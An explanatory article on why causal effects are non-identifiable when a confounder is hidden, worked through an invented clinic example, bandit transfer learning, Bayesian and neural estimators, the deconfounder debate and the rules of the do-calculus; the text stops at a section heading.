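# Why causal effects can be non-identifiable when a confounder is unobserved, and what that means for transfer learning

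## Causal models, interventions and learning from another agent's records

A causal effect is the average outcome that would follow if someone took a given action in every case. Doctors, economists and designers of machine learning systems often have to estimate these effects from records of actions that other people chose for their own reasons. Sometimes an unrecorded reason for the action also affects the outcome. This common cause, called a hidden confounder, can make the causal effect non-identifiable, which roughly means that the records are consistent with more than one value of the effect, and more records of the same kind would not show which is correct.

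The problem matters for transfer learning, which reuses one agent's experience to speed up another's learning. An agent here is anything that picks actions and collects results, such as a physician or a program. The target agent learns from the existing records of the source agent. It has to work out which action is best from those records, even though the source agent saw more than it wrote down.

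Gong, You and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Transfer Learning via Causal Bounds*, give two cases in which records omit a confounder. In the first, a healthcare system's files list each patient's treatment, outcome, age and weight but lack genetic markers or particular risk factors, because past testing was limited or the data were masked for privacy. In the second, a human drives a car that will later drive itself. The car logs the driver's actions and radar signals but not the driver's judgement of the road. That judgement influenced the driver's actions, and the road conditions it was based on also affect the safety of the trip.

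### Structural causal models and causal diagrams

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that determine each variable from its direct causes, together with a probability distribution over the unobserved causes. The definition is Judea Pearl's, and *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) builds a general theory of learning agents on it. Its version of an SCM has four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; variables inside the model; a function for each of those inside variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. All the randomness comes from the background variables, so once their values are fixed, the functions determine everything else.

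A small invented clinic shows the parts at work. Let U = 1 stand for severe illness and U = 0 for mild illness, with half the patients in each group. Let A = 1 mean that the doctor treats the patient, and Y = 1 that the patient recovers. The doctors can see how ill a patient is, and they treat severe cases with probability 0.9 and mild cases with probability 0.1. The chance of recovery, r(A, U), depends on both the treatment and the severity:

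| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mild illness | 0.9 | 0.8 |

As equations:

A = 1 if ε₁ < 0.1 + 0.8U, and 0 otherwise

Y = 1 if ε₂ < r(A, U), and 0 otherwise

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, independent of each other and of U. They represent all the small chance events that affect whether a doctor treats or a patient recovers. U is the only confounder because it is the only one of these variables that enters both equations.

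The causal diagram of an SCM is a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The clinic's diagram has the arrows U → A, U → Y and A → Y. When U is hidden, many authors omit it and draw a dashed double-headed arrow between A and Y instead. An arrow only allows for a direct influence, so the diagram's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, each of which rules one out. The diagram contains no numbers, so nobody can tell from it alone which action is better. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models that have the same diagram but differ by one sign in the equation for the outcome, and the best action in the first is the worst in the second.

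### What the records show

The observational distribution is the joint distribution of the recorded variables when nobody intervenes. To compute it from an SCM, one takes each possible setting of the background variables, solves the equations in causal order (A before Y), and adds that setting's probability to whatever result comes out. For 1,000 patients at the clinic the expected counts are these:

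| | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 450 | 225 | 50 | 15 |
| Mild illness | 50 | 45 | 450 | 360 |
| All patients | 500 | 270 | 500 | 375 |

A file that leaves out severity has only the last row. It gives the recorded averages, which are the mean outcomes among cases where the doctor chose each action: E[Y | A=1] = 270/500 = 0.54 and E[Y | A=0] = 375/500 = 0.75. Treated patients did better than untreated ones in both severity groups, as the first two rows show, but these averages make treatment look harmful. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, comes entirely from who got treated. Nine in ten treated patients were severely ill, compared with one in ten untreated patients.

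Confounding can also make an action look more effective than it is. Bareinboim and colleagues recall that the statistician Ronald Fisher, looking at pesticide data, suspected that farmers tended to spray the best parts of their land, so the sprayed plots did well at the end of the season for reasons that had little to do with the spray.

### Interventions and the back-door adjustment

The target agent needs the causal effect of the action rather than the recorded average. Pearl's do-operator lets us write this effect as E[Y | do(A=a)], the expected outcome when A is set to a. The intervention do(A=a) replaces the equation for A with the constant a and leaves every other equation and the distribution of the background variables unchanged. On the diagram, this removes all arrows into A. At the clinic, do(A=1) describes a world in which every patient gets the treatment regardless of severity.

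Someone who knew the clinic's equations could simply calculate it. A target agent does not know them, and has to get from the records to the intervention some other way. If the records include severity, there is a way. Split the effect by severity:

E[Y | do(A=a)] = Σᵤ E[Y | do(A=a), U=u] · P(U=u | do(A=a))

Both factors on the right still involve an intervention, and the diagram allows one to get rid of it in each. Among patients of the same severity, only chance separated the treated from the untreated, so the average outcome of those who happened to get action a equals the average under do(A=a). And treating people does not change how ill they were beforehand, so P(U=u | do(A=a)) is just P(U=u). What remains is the back-door adjustment:

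E[Y | do(A=a)] = Σᵤ E[Y | A=a, U=u] · P(U=u)

For the clinic this gives

E[Y | do(A=1)] = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

E[Y | do(A=0)] = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

Treatment raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points, where the recorded averages had it lowering the rate by 21. One can write the recorded average in nearly the same form:

E[Y | A=a] = Σᵤ E[Y | A=a, U=u] · P(U=u | A=a)

The two sums use the same recovery rates but different weights. In the adjustment, severe and mild cases each get weight 0.5, their share among all patients. In the recorded average, they are weighted by their shares among patients who got action a, which are 0.9 severe and 0.1 mild for the treated, and 0.1 severe and 0.9 mild for the untreated. If the doctors had chosen each patient's treatment by tossing a coin, the two sets of weights would agree and so would the two averages, which was Fisher's reason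 for randomising experiments.

The name refers to back-door paths in the diagram. A back-door path from A to Y is a chain of arrows, pointing in any direction, that begins with an arrow into A. The clinic has one, A ← U → Y, which creates an association between treatment and outcome that is not due to the treatment's effect. Holding U fixed blocks this path, and no other variable in the clinic example does. In general, adjustment works with any set of recorded variables that blocks every back-door path and contains nothing the action influences. If the doctors had chosen treatments using only a triage score, and the score were in the file, adjusting for the score would work as well as adjusting for severity.

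So the adjustment requires a record of U for each patient. A population survey showing that half of all such patients are severely ill would supply P(U=u), but not the recovery rates within each group.

Adjusting for U also requires both actions to occur at every level of U. The clinic barely meets this condition, with 50 severe cases in every 1,000 left untreated and 50 mild cases treated. The condition fails in a more extreme example from Bareinboim and colleagues, where the hidden variable is age on a scale from 0 to 1. The physician gives one drug to everybody above 0.8 and another to everybody below. With the drug effect set at 0.1, the first drug cures 40 per cent of patients when everyone takes it, and the second cures 30 per cent. In the records, the first drug cures nobody, since no one above 0.8 recovers on either drug, and the second cures 37.5 per cent. Recording every patient's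 age would not make adjustment possible in that clinic, because no younger patient ever took the first drug.

### Policies, bandits and regret

A policy is a rule that picks actions from what the agent observes. The behaviour policy is the one the source agent used to choose the recorded actions; at the clinic it is "treat severe cases with probability 0.9 and mild ones with probability 0.1". An agent can intervene by replacing the equation for A with either a constant or its own policy. The doctors' policy yields a recovery rate of 0.645. Treating everyone yields 0.70, and no rule based on severity does better, because treatment helps both groups. The source agent therefore did not act optimally, even though it observed more than the target agent can.

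The multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is the simplest setting in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error. On each trial the agent picks one of several actions ("arms") and receives a reward. Before choosing, it sees nothing that distinguishes one trial from another. The value of an arm is its causal effect, μₐ = E[Y | do(A=a)]. In a contextual bandit, the agent observes some context W, such as a patient's age, before it chooses, so it needs to know E[Y | do(A=a), W=w] for each context. If doctors can see severity but a program treating the same patients cannot, the doctors face a contextual bandit and the program faces an ordinary one.

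Regret measures how much an agent loses while it learns: the reward lost, summed over trials, compared with always taking the best action. If μ* is the value of the best arm, Δₐ = μ* − μₐ the shortfall of arm a, and nₐ(T) the number of times the agent picks that arm in T trials, then

regret after T trials = T·μ* − Σₜ E[Yₜ] = Σₐ Δₐ · E[nₐ(T)]

At the clinic, Δ is 0 for treating and 0.15 for withholding treatment, so each untreated patient adds 0.15 of a recovery to the regret. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of trials, so its average loss per trial shrinks towards zero.

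A bandit agent can always learn without anybody's records. Its own choices depend only on its own rule and on what it observes, so the arrow from U into A is gone, and the average reward it collects from an arm settles on the arm's causal effect. The price is the trials it spends on the worse arm. Suppose the agent tosses a coin for the first n patients and then sticks with whichever action did better. For two arms, Bareinboim and colleagues derive an upper bound on the regret of this plan, and the bound is lowest at about

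n = (8/Δ²) · log(TΔ²/4)

With Δ = 0.15 and T = 10,000 patients, the formula gives about 1,430 coin tosses. About half of them withhold a treatment that works, so roughly 107 fewer patients recover. The formula is cautious. In a simulation with a gap of 0.1 and 5,000 trials, 500 coin tosses did best among the five lengths tried, far fewer than the formula gives. Even so, the agent loses some recoveries whenever it learns by experimenting, and it loses none by reading a file of past cases.

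### From the source agent to the target agent

A hidden confounder makes transfer difficult even when the source and target environments are the same. This problem is more basic than the usual concern, which is that the new setting may differ from the old one. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) addresses that concern, using records from environments that may not match the target's and requiring the agent to have some knowledge of where they differ. Gong and colleagues also allow for such differences. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, instead study source and target agents that act in the same environment, with the same actions, rewards and causes, and differ only in what they observe. At the clinic, this means that the patients and the drug are the same, and recovery follows the same equation whoever decides on the treatment.

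What the target agent can learn then depends on what it observes about the patient and which variables the records include. Zhang and Bareinboim begin with a target agent that observes U, as the source agent did, and whose records include U. This agent can estimate the effect of treatment directly from the records, because E[Y | do(A=a), U=u] equals E[Y | A=a, U=u]. Severe cases, for example, recover at a rate of 0.5 with treatment and 0.3 without. Standard methods for learning from another policy's data rely on this equality, and their users often assume, without saying so, that both agents observe the same variables.

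In the next case, the target agent can no longer observe U, but the records still include it. The agent cannot tailor its choice to severity, but the back-door adjustment still gives 0.70 for treating and 0.55 for not treating, so it should treat everyone.

In the remaining case, the target agent observes the source agent's actions and outcomes but has no record of U. Its data consist of four proportions: 27 per cent of patients were treated and recovered, 23 per cent were treated and did not recover, 37.5 per cent were untreated and recovered, and 12.5 per cent were untreated and did not recover. The agent cannot apply the back-door adjustment without data on U, and more records of the same kind would only make its estimates of these four proportions more precise.

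## What non-identifiability means

Equations other than the clinic's also produce these four proportions. In a hypothetical second clinic, half the patients are still severely ill, but severity affects neither treatment nor recovery. The doctors toss a fair coin to decide whom to treat, and a patient recovers with probability 0.54 with the treatment and 0.75 without it. This gives exactly the proportions in the file: 0.5 × 0.54 = 27 per cent of all patients are treated and recover, 23 per cent are treated and do not recover, 37.5 per cent are untreated and recover, and 12.5 per cent are untreated and do not recover.

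Call this the coin-toss clinic, and the original one the severity clinic. Nothing confounds the coin-toss clinic, so its recorded averages are its causal effects, and the two clinics call for opposite decisions:

| | Severity clinic | Coin-toss clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded average, treated | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Recorded average, untreated | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Recovery rate if everyone gets the treatment | 0.70 | 0.54 |
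| Recovery rate if nobody does | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Better action | Treat | Do not treat |

Any estimation method takes the records as its input, and the two clinics' records match, so it returns the same estimate for both. Because the true effects differ, that estimate must be wrong for at least one clinic.

### Pearl's definition and a pair of models that meets it

Zhang and Bareinboim use Judea Pearl's definition of identifiability. Take any two SCMs, M₁ and M₂, that are compatible with a given causal diagram and give the recorded variables the same distribution, with a positive probability for every combination of values. The causal effect is identifiable from the diagram if all such pairs agree on it:

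if P₁(a, y) = P₂(a, y) > 0 for all a and y, then P₁(Y=y | do(A=a)) = P₂(Y=y | do(A=a)) for all a and y

A single pair that disagrees makes the effect non-identifiable, and the two clinics are such a pair. (The do-calculus, Pearl's set of rules for rewriting interventional expressions in terms of the records, yields a formula exactly when no such pair exists.)

Zhang and Bareinboim prove non-identifiability for the same diagram with a pair of their own, and its records look even more harmless than the clinic's. There are two hidden binary causes, U₁ and U₂, independent of each other and each equal to 1 with probability 0.9. The source agent sees U₁ and copies it, so A = U₁. The two models differ only in the equation for the outcome:

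Matching model: Y = A ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₂

Inert model: Y = U₂

The symbol ⊕ is the exclusive-or, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In the matching model, A ⊕ U₁ is 0 if the action matches U₁ and 1 if it does not. Y therefore equals U₂ when they match, which gives a success probability of 0.9, and 1 − U₂ when they don't, which gives 0.1. For example, U₁ could be a patient's blood type and the two actions could be two drugs, each of which suits one type.

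The source agent always matches, so both models show a success rate of 0.9 for either arm. An analyst would find no association at all between action and outcome. But an agent that cannot see U₁ and always picks the same arm matches only as often as that value of U₁ comes up. In the matching model this gives

E[Y | do(A=1)] = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

E[Y | do(A=0)] = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

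In the inert model both effects are 0.9, so the choice of arm doesn't change the probability of success. In the other model the choice changes it by 0.64, yet both models fit the records. Every combination of action and outcome occurs (the rarest, A = 0 with Y = 0, in 1 per cent of trials), so both models also satisfy the positivity condition.

### A hidden switch that keeps all the arrows

Each pair includes a model that omits at least one arrow from the assumed diagram, which has U → A, U → Y and A → Y. The coin-toss clinic uses neither arrow out of U, and the inert model has no arrow from A to Y. Both are compatible with the diagram on the usual reading, where an arrow permits an influence without requiring one. But Gong and colleagues count a model as compatible only if its diagram equals the assumed one, which excludes both. If everyone knows that doctors look at severity, the coin-toss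 clinic is also false as a description of the clinic. Under the stricter definition, we therefore still have to answer the objection that ruling out such models might seem to rescue the estimate.

Suppose the disease comes in two strains that the doctors can tell apart and the file does not mention. Patients with strain 1 follow the equations of the severity clinic, and patients with strain 2 follow those of the coin-toss clinic. The strain is a hidden switch, independent of severity, and a share λ of patients have strain 1. Within each strain the four proportions are the same, so they are the same in the mixture, whatever λ is. The effects, however, are weighted averages:

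E[Y | do(A=1)] = 0.70λ + 0.54(1 − λ)

E[Y | do(A=0)] = 0.55λ + 0.75(1 − λ)

For any λ above 0, the hidden variables affect both treatment and recovery, and treatment affects recovery, so every arrow in the graph is present. With λ = 0.01, the effects are 0.542 and 0.748, close to those of the coin-toss clinic. Treating is the better action only if λ exceeds 7/12 (about 0.58), and the file contains no information about λ.

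The same construction works for any two models that fit the records, as long as the assumptions allow one more hidden variable. If an effect can be 0.54 or 0.70, it can also be any value in between, and the full identified set is wider than that. To exclude the models near the coin-toss end, an analyst would have to assume that severity matters by at least some amount, which a diagram doesn't specify.

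### The role of the diagram, the data and the assumptions

Gong and colleagues build such claims into the definition of non-identifiability. They add to the assumed diagram a set of constraints on the joint distribution of all the variables, including hidden ones. A model is compatible if it has that diagram and satisfies every constraint, and a quantity is non-identifiable if two compatible models give it different values. Agreement with the records is one such constraint. Others include a known distribution of U, perhaps from a population study; a tolerance around estimated proportions; and a limit on how much U can shift the odds of an action, which statisticians call a marginal sensitivity model.

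In the clinic example, some of these constraints help more than others. A survey that finds half of all such patients severely ill does not help, because half are severely ill in both clinics. A cap on how much a hidden variable can shift the odds of treatment can rule out many possibilities, but it can also rule out the true one. In the severity clinic, the odds of treatment are 9 to 1 for severe cases and 1 to 9 for mild ones, a ratio of 81. An analyst who assumes that no hidden variable shifts the odds by more than a factor of 10 rules out the severity clinic and keeps the coin-toss clinic, which is an error if the severity clinic is the real one.

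Identifiability therefore depends on which variables are recorded. The effect at the clinic is identifiable by the back-door adjustment if the file includes severity, but not otherwise. The same drug for the same disease could have an identifiable effect in one hospital's records and a non-identifiable effect in another's.

The two definitions also differ in scope. Pearl's covers every distribution that the diagram could produce, so an effect is non-identifiable if any two models that fit the diagram have the same observational distribution but different effects. The exclusive-or pair is therefore enough to make the clinic's effect non-identifiable from its diagram, even though that pair's records look nothing like the clinic's. Gong and colleagues' version includes the observational distribution among the constraints, so it concerns only the records at hand. Showing non-identifiability in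 that sense requires two models that both produce those records but have different effects, as the two clinics do.

An effect can be non-identifiable by Pearl's definition even when a particular set of records determines it exactly. Suppose a lottery influences who gets a treatment and affects recovery in no other way. Among the winners, half got the treatment and recovered. Among the losers, half got the treatment and did not recover. Because the lottery makes winners and losers alike, at least half of all patients would recover with the treatment and at least half would not. The share who would recover if treated is therefore exactly 0.5, whatever the doctors saw that was not recorded. The effect is still non-identifiable because most other records from that diagram would leave a range of values. With the clinic's diagram, records in which both actions occur and some treated patients recover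 can never determine the effect, because they fit both a model in which U does nothing and a model in which the untreated patients could never have recovered with the treatment.

### Sampling error, missing coverage and unknown direction

More records reduce sampling error but do not resolve non-identifiability. With 500 treated patients, chance typically moves the recorded average of 0.54 by about 2 percentage points, and with 50,000 by about 0.2. The 16-point gap between the two clinics' values for treating everyone does not shrink. In Gong and colleagues' framework, the tolerance for sampling error shrinks towards zero as records accumulate, and the lower and upper causal bounds converge to their true values, which may still differ from each other.

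Missing coverage is a separate problem. Recording the confounder does not fix it, as the example of the physician who prescribed by age showed. In the clinic's case, by contrast, recording severity would solve the problem. Pearl's positivity condition keeps the definition from depending on records in which some combinations of values never occur.

A causal effect can also be non-identifiable because nobody knows which variable is the cause. If two variables are linearly related with normally distributed noise, an equation for the second in terms of the first fits exactly as well as one for the first in terms of the second, even with no hidden confounder. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural network that estimates causal effects from tables of data without a causal diagram. On simulated linear systems with five features, its estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the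 true effects when the noise was not normal, and 0.79 when it was. In the clinic example, the direction of every arrow is known, since treatment comes before recovery, but the effect of treatment is still non-identifiable.

### What a Bayesian learns from unlimited records

One might hope that a Bayesian could get further, since Bayesian methods return an answer whether or not the effect is identifiable. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability for each possible model, and updates it:

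P(M | data) ∝ P(data | M) · P(M)

As data accumulate, the weight of models that predict the wrong proportions goes to zero. But the severity clinic and the coin-toss clinic give every possible file the same probability, P(data | M), so their relative weight after a million patients is the same as it was before the first.

Suppose only these two clinics are possible and the analyst gives each a probability of one half. The average effect is 0.62 for treating and 0.65 for not treating, so the analyst withholds the treatment. A colleague who gives the severity clinic a probability of 0.7 gets 0.652 for treating and 0.61 for not treating, and so treats. Both read the same file, and a longer one would not settle their disagreement, which comes entirely from the prior. The decision again changes when the probability of the severity clinic is 7/12.

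In general, the posterior converges to the prior restricted to the models that fit the records. Bellot and Dhir (2026) prove this for the estimator discussed below in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*. Flaxman and colleagues conclude that when the effect is not identifiable, the posterior mean converges to the average effect over the models that fit, weighted by the prior alone. They also show that the error cannot fall below a limit set by how much the effect varies among those models.

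### Networks trained on simulated interventions

A larger predictive model does not help either. At best, a network that predicts recovery from treatment would reproduce 0.54 and 0.75, the correct predictions for patients whose doctors chose the action. Since 2025 several groups have tried a more ambitious approach based on the prior-data fitted network, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that takes a whole table as input and predicts new cases without further training. Its developers train it beforehand on a great many synthetic tables, and the procedure for generating those tables acts as its prior.

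Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) added interventions to the training method in *Do-PFN*. At each training step, they draw a random structural causal model (SCM), generate a table of observational data from it, and intervene on the action in the same SCM. They train the network to predict the outcomes of the intervention from the observational table, without giving it the causal diagram. The network is small, with 7.3 million parameters, and training took 48 hours on one graphics card.

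Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on six kinds of causal diagram, with 100 synthetic datasets each. One had a hidden confounder and a non-identifiable effect. Do-PFN still predicted the outcomes of interventions in that case with less error than ordinary regression methods, including a twin network trained on the same kind of tables to predict observational outcomes. It also predicted a broad range of possible outcomes, and its prediction intervals contained the true outcome about as often as they should have. In the identifiable cases, its intervals were slightly too wide.

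Robertson and colleagues suggest that a method can do well on an effect the data do not determine because the process behind the data can leave traces that narrow down the possible effects. This is plausible for some kinds of equations, but the traces are informative only if the prior excludes equations that don't leave them. The data from the two clinics contain no such traces. The network's good calibration has a similar limit, since it was measured on simulated data, where the prior can match the process that generated the tables. Robertson and colleagues write that the network's accuracy depends on how well the prior captures real causal systems, and that the relation between its learned uncertainty and formal causal bounds is still an open problem.

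Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, argue against using a single prior over identifiable and non-identifiable cases. Suppose the user's setting is identifiable, but the prior also gives weight to models that fit the same records and violate the user's assumptions. They prove that the estimate then does not converge to the true effect unless those models' errors cancel. Their system, CausalFM, therefore has the user first choose a setting, such as back-door adjustment or an instrument (a recorded variable that influences the action but affects the outcome only through it). They then train the network only on models that satisfy that setting's assumptions.

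Their experiments slightly favour CausalFM. On ten synthetic datasets without hidden confounding, its error in estimating effects for particular kinds of patient was 0.515, against 0.586 for Do-PFN, with standard deviations of about 0.2. With a hidden confounder and a binary instrument, the errors were 0.422 and 0.523, and the best conventional method nearly matched CausalFM at 0.427. With a continuous instrument, that conventional method did better than either network. In the instrument setting, CausalFM can identify the effect because it assumes that the outcome is a sum of separate contributions from the treatment and the hidden confounder. The severity clinic would violate this assumption, because treatment adds 0.2 to the recovery rate of severe cases and 0.1 to that of mild ones. CausalFM also has no setting for a file with only treatments and outcomes. Ma and colleagues recommend a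 sensitivity analysis to users who doubt their assumptions.

The two groups differ mostly over who should supply the assumptions, rather than over which network is better. In *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) leave Do-PFN out of their comparison because, they say, its non-identifiable formulation makes it overestimate uncertainty. This is a fair complaint for a user who knows that there is no hidden confounder, but a wide spread is the right answer for the clinic's target agent. Melnychuk and colleagues also find that the prior can cause problems even when the effect is identifiable. Existing networks can favour models with little confounding, even by recorded variables, so strongly that their estimates of the average effect stay biased as the data grow. A correction from classical statistics removes this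 bias, but it requires the effect to be identifiable.

Bellot and Dhir treat non-identifiability as the normal case and aim to find the whole identified set. This requires a prior that includes every compatible model, which they can construct when the variables have finitely many values. For the clinic's diagram, a hidden variable with eight values is enough to represent any model. Each value specifies whether the patient will be treated and which of four ways they respond to treatment: recover either way, recover only with it, recover only without it, or never recover. Bellot and Dhir draw random diagrams and random probabilities for the hidden values, and train a network to output a distribution over the possible values of an effect.

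They prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently capable network, the range of this distribution converges to the identified set. Its shape inside that range still depends on the prior, so its peak is not evidence about where the effect lies. They tested the network on pairs of binary variables, for which exact bounds are known, and averaged over all interventional and counterfactual quantities:

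| Records | Average width, network | Average width, older sampling method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The intervals contained the true value in at least 99 per cent of cases. With forty times as many records, the network's intervals narrowed from 0.70 to 0.63, where the two methods gave the same width. The network's advantage is speed. It takes 25 milliseconds to process 400 records, while the older method takes 1.5 seconds.

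FADO, by contrast, returns a single number per feature. Flaxman and colleagues trained it on eleven families of SCMs, some with hidden confounders, to estimate how much the outcome would change if someone raised a feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. Because the training penalises squared error, the ideal output is the posterior mean. Treatment raises the recovery rate by 0.15 in the severity clinic and lowers it by 0.21 in the coin-toss clinic, so if the two clinics are weighted equally, the posterior mean is −0.03. A reader could conclude that the treatment hardly matters, which is false in both clinics.

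In their tests, the correlation between estimated and true effects was lowest, at 0.74, for linear systems with a hidden confounder, and ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 for the other ten families. That is still well above the 0.60 from raw correlations between feature and outcome, but the test systems came from the same families as the training systems, so the prior was right by construction. A harder test used real patient characteristics with simulated outcomes and an added column that was a noisy copy of the hidden confounder. Changing this column would have had no effect on the outcome, but FADO estimated its average effect at between 0.34 and 0.81 standard deviations of the outcome, depending on how the outcome was simulated. Ordinary multivariate regression estimated it at between 0.06 and 0.37. Flaxman and colleagues recommend their network for ranking features and advise against relying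 on its effect sizes.

### Computational identifiability

Perhaps the definition of identifiability should include a prior if the answer depends on one anyway. Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026) propose such a definition in *Computational Identifiability*. They fix a prior over SCMs, a class of estimators (for example, networks with a given architecture), a sample size, an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. A causal quantity is computationally identifiable if some estimator in the class comes within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, over random draws of models from the prior and data from those models. In practice, they train a network on simulated examples and count how often its estimate is within ε of the true value.

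The proposal addresses a gap in Pearl's definition, which assumes unlimited data and doesn't help someone who has only 100 records or must choose between several valid sets of adjustment variables. In one of the paper's experiments, which compared three valid sets, the set with the smallest error depended on the kind of equations in the prior, although the differences were small.

Their experiment on hidden confounding mixed observational records with records from an intervention. A parameter set the confounder's strength, from none to complete, and random neural networks served as the equations for action and outcome. The goal was to estimate the effect of raising each person's action by one unit above what it would otherwise have been. Adding interventional records improved the estimates sharply, most of all under strong confounding. But when all the records were interventional, the estimates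 were worse than when none were. The intervention set actions at random between −1 and 1, so those records did not show which actions people would have taken on their own. The effect being estimated depends on that information.

Other results show how much the verdict on identifiability depends on the search procedure. When Bynum and colleagues estimated effects on individuals, increasing the number of records from 100 to 1,000 could make the estimates substantially worse. In another comparison, a network that averaged over the records explained 47 per cent of the variation in individual effects, while one that could compare records explained 89 per cent. Bynum and colleagues describe their notion of identifiability as conditional on the prior and the search procedure.

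Under hidden confounding, the dependence on the prior is the more serious problem. If the prior gives the severity clinic a probability of 0.95 and the coin-toss clinic 0.05, an estimator that ignores the file and always returns 0.70 is right with probability 0.95. The effect of treating everyone then counts as computationally identifiable at δ = 0.05, for any tolerance, even though the records contributed nothing. It is reasonable to act on this result if there are good grounds for the prior, but without them the result is only a guess.

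### The dispute over the deconfounder

The most prominent attempt to get around a hidden confounder is the "deconfounder", which Yixin Wang and David Blei proposed in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018). It uses more actions rather than more records, and applies when each case involves many actions and one outcome. In an example from a follow-up, *Multiple Causes* (2019), a person's unrecorded lifestyle influences both how much they eat of many foods and their body fat. Because lifestyle affects many foods at once, the amounts eaten are statistically dependent on each other. The deconfounder fits a statistical model to the food data alone and constructs a variable that, when held fixed, makes these amounts independent. It then adjusts for this "substitute confounder" as if it were a recorded one.

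The method cannot be applied to the clinic example because there is only one treatment. But suppose doctors could prescribe any of ten drugs and gave more of them to sicker patients. The number of drugs a patient received would then be a fairly good indicator of severity, and adjusting for it seems clearly better than not adjusting at all.

D'Amour (2019) answered with two worked counterexamples in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*. In both, the actions carry information about the confounder, yet several contradictory causal conclusions still fit the data. D'Amour's later *Comment* (2019) explains that this difficulty arises because the actions cannot serve both as measurements of the confounder and as the treatments whose effects one wants to know. In the ten-drug example, if severity can be determined exactly from the prescriptions, then no mild case received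 all ten drugs, so the file has no information on what all ten would do to a mild case, which is the coverage problem again. If severity can be determined only roughly, some confounding remains after the adjustment, and we cannot tell from the records how much.

*The Blessings of Multiple Causes* replies to D'Amour. Its identification theorems rest on assumptions that D'Amour did not make, and they concern causal quantities other than the one D'Amour targeted, the average outcome under a given setting of all the actions. Where the assumptions fail, the paper recommends checking the posterior distribution, which should stay flat if the effect is not identified. This check works if the prior is flat. With an informative prior, the posterior can be narrow even when the effect is not identified, like that of an analyst who was nearly sure of the severity clinic from the start.

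Ogburn and Shpitser (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, challenged the foundation of the method with counterexamples to its first three lemmas. They denied that a variable that makes the actions independent must capture everything that confounds them. In *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020), Wang and Blei restated the theory with a more precise version of the assumption that no hidden variable confounds just one of the actions, and argued that the counterexamples do not satisfy the theory's requirements. Ogburn and Shpitser then added a note to their paper, arguing that the reply, which Wang and Blei called a clarification, had introduced two new assumptions. They agreed that the adjustment controls for confounding under those assumptions.

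## What the do-calculus can derive when a confounder is hidden

The deconfounder dispute was about whether certain assumptions justified a certain adjustment. Judea Pearl's do-calculus, published in 1995, is a general method for settling such questions when the assumptions take the form of a causal diagram. It consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain an intervention. If an analyst can use them to turn P(Y=y | do(A=a)), or P(y | do(a)) for short, into an expression without any do, the records are enough to compute the effect. This can make an expensive experiment unnecessary. Bareinboim and colleagues cite a median cost of $41,117 per patient, from a survey of trials for drugs approved in the United States in 2015 and 2016.

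### Reading independence from a diagram

Each rule comes with a condition that one checks on the diagram, using a test called d-separation. The test finds variables that must be independent in every model with that diagram. It looks at each path between two variables, where a path may follow arrows in either direction, and asks whether the path can carry an association. That depends on the variables along the way and on which of them the analyst holds fixed:

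- A chain such as A → M → Y, or a fork such as A ← U → Y, is open. Holding the middle variable fixed blocks it.
- A collider, where two arrows meet as in A → Y ← U, is blocked. Holding the middle variable fixed, or anything that it influences, opens it.

A longer path is blocked if any point along it is blocked. A set of variables d-separates A from Y if holding those variables fixed blocks every path between A and Y.

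Colliders are less intuitive. Suppose the doctors at the clinic chose treatments by coin toss, so that treated and untreated patients were equally ill on average. Among the patients who recovered, however, 36 per cent of the treated and 27 per cent of the untreated would have been severely ill, because severe cases more often need the treatment to recover. Looking only at recovered patients holds Y fixed, which creates an association between treatment and severity that the whole group doesn't have.

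### The three rules

In the rules below, X is the set of variables already set by intervention, W is the set of variables the analyst observes, and B is the set of variables whose role changes. X and W can be empty.

**Rule 1** lets us add or drop an observation b: P(y | do(x), b, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate B from Y in the diagram without the arrows into X.

**Rule 2** allows exchanging an intervention for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(b), w) = P(y | do(x), b, w) if X and W d-separate B from Y in the diagram without the arrows into X and out of B.

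**Rule 3, adding or dropping an intervention.** P(y | do(x), do(b), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate B from Y in the diagram without the arrows into X and the arrows into B. (If some member of B influences W after the arrows into X are gone, the arrows into that member stay.)

The rules delete the arrows into X because an intervention on X cuts them. The other deletions leave only the paths that could make the two sides of the equation differ. Without the arrows out of B, only back-door paths from B remain, and if all of these are blocked, it makes no difference whether someone sets B to b or observes that B is b. Without the arrows into B, only paths out of B remain, and if none of them reaches Y, setting B does not affect Y. Rule 3 has an exception for cases where W carries information about B, and therefore about B's causes, because an intervention on B destroys the information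 about its causes.

Rule 1 is convenient but redundant. Huang and Valtorta point out in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2006) that an observation rule 1 would remove can instead be turned into an intervention by rule 2 and then dropped by rule 3. Both steps are valid whenever rule 1 applies, since deleting more arrows can only separate more variables.

### Applying the rules to the clinic

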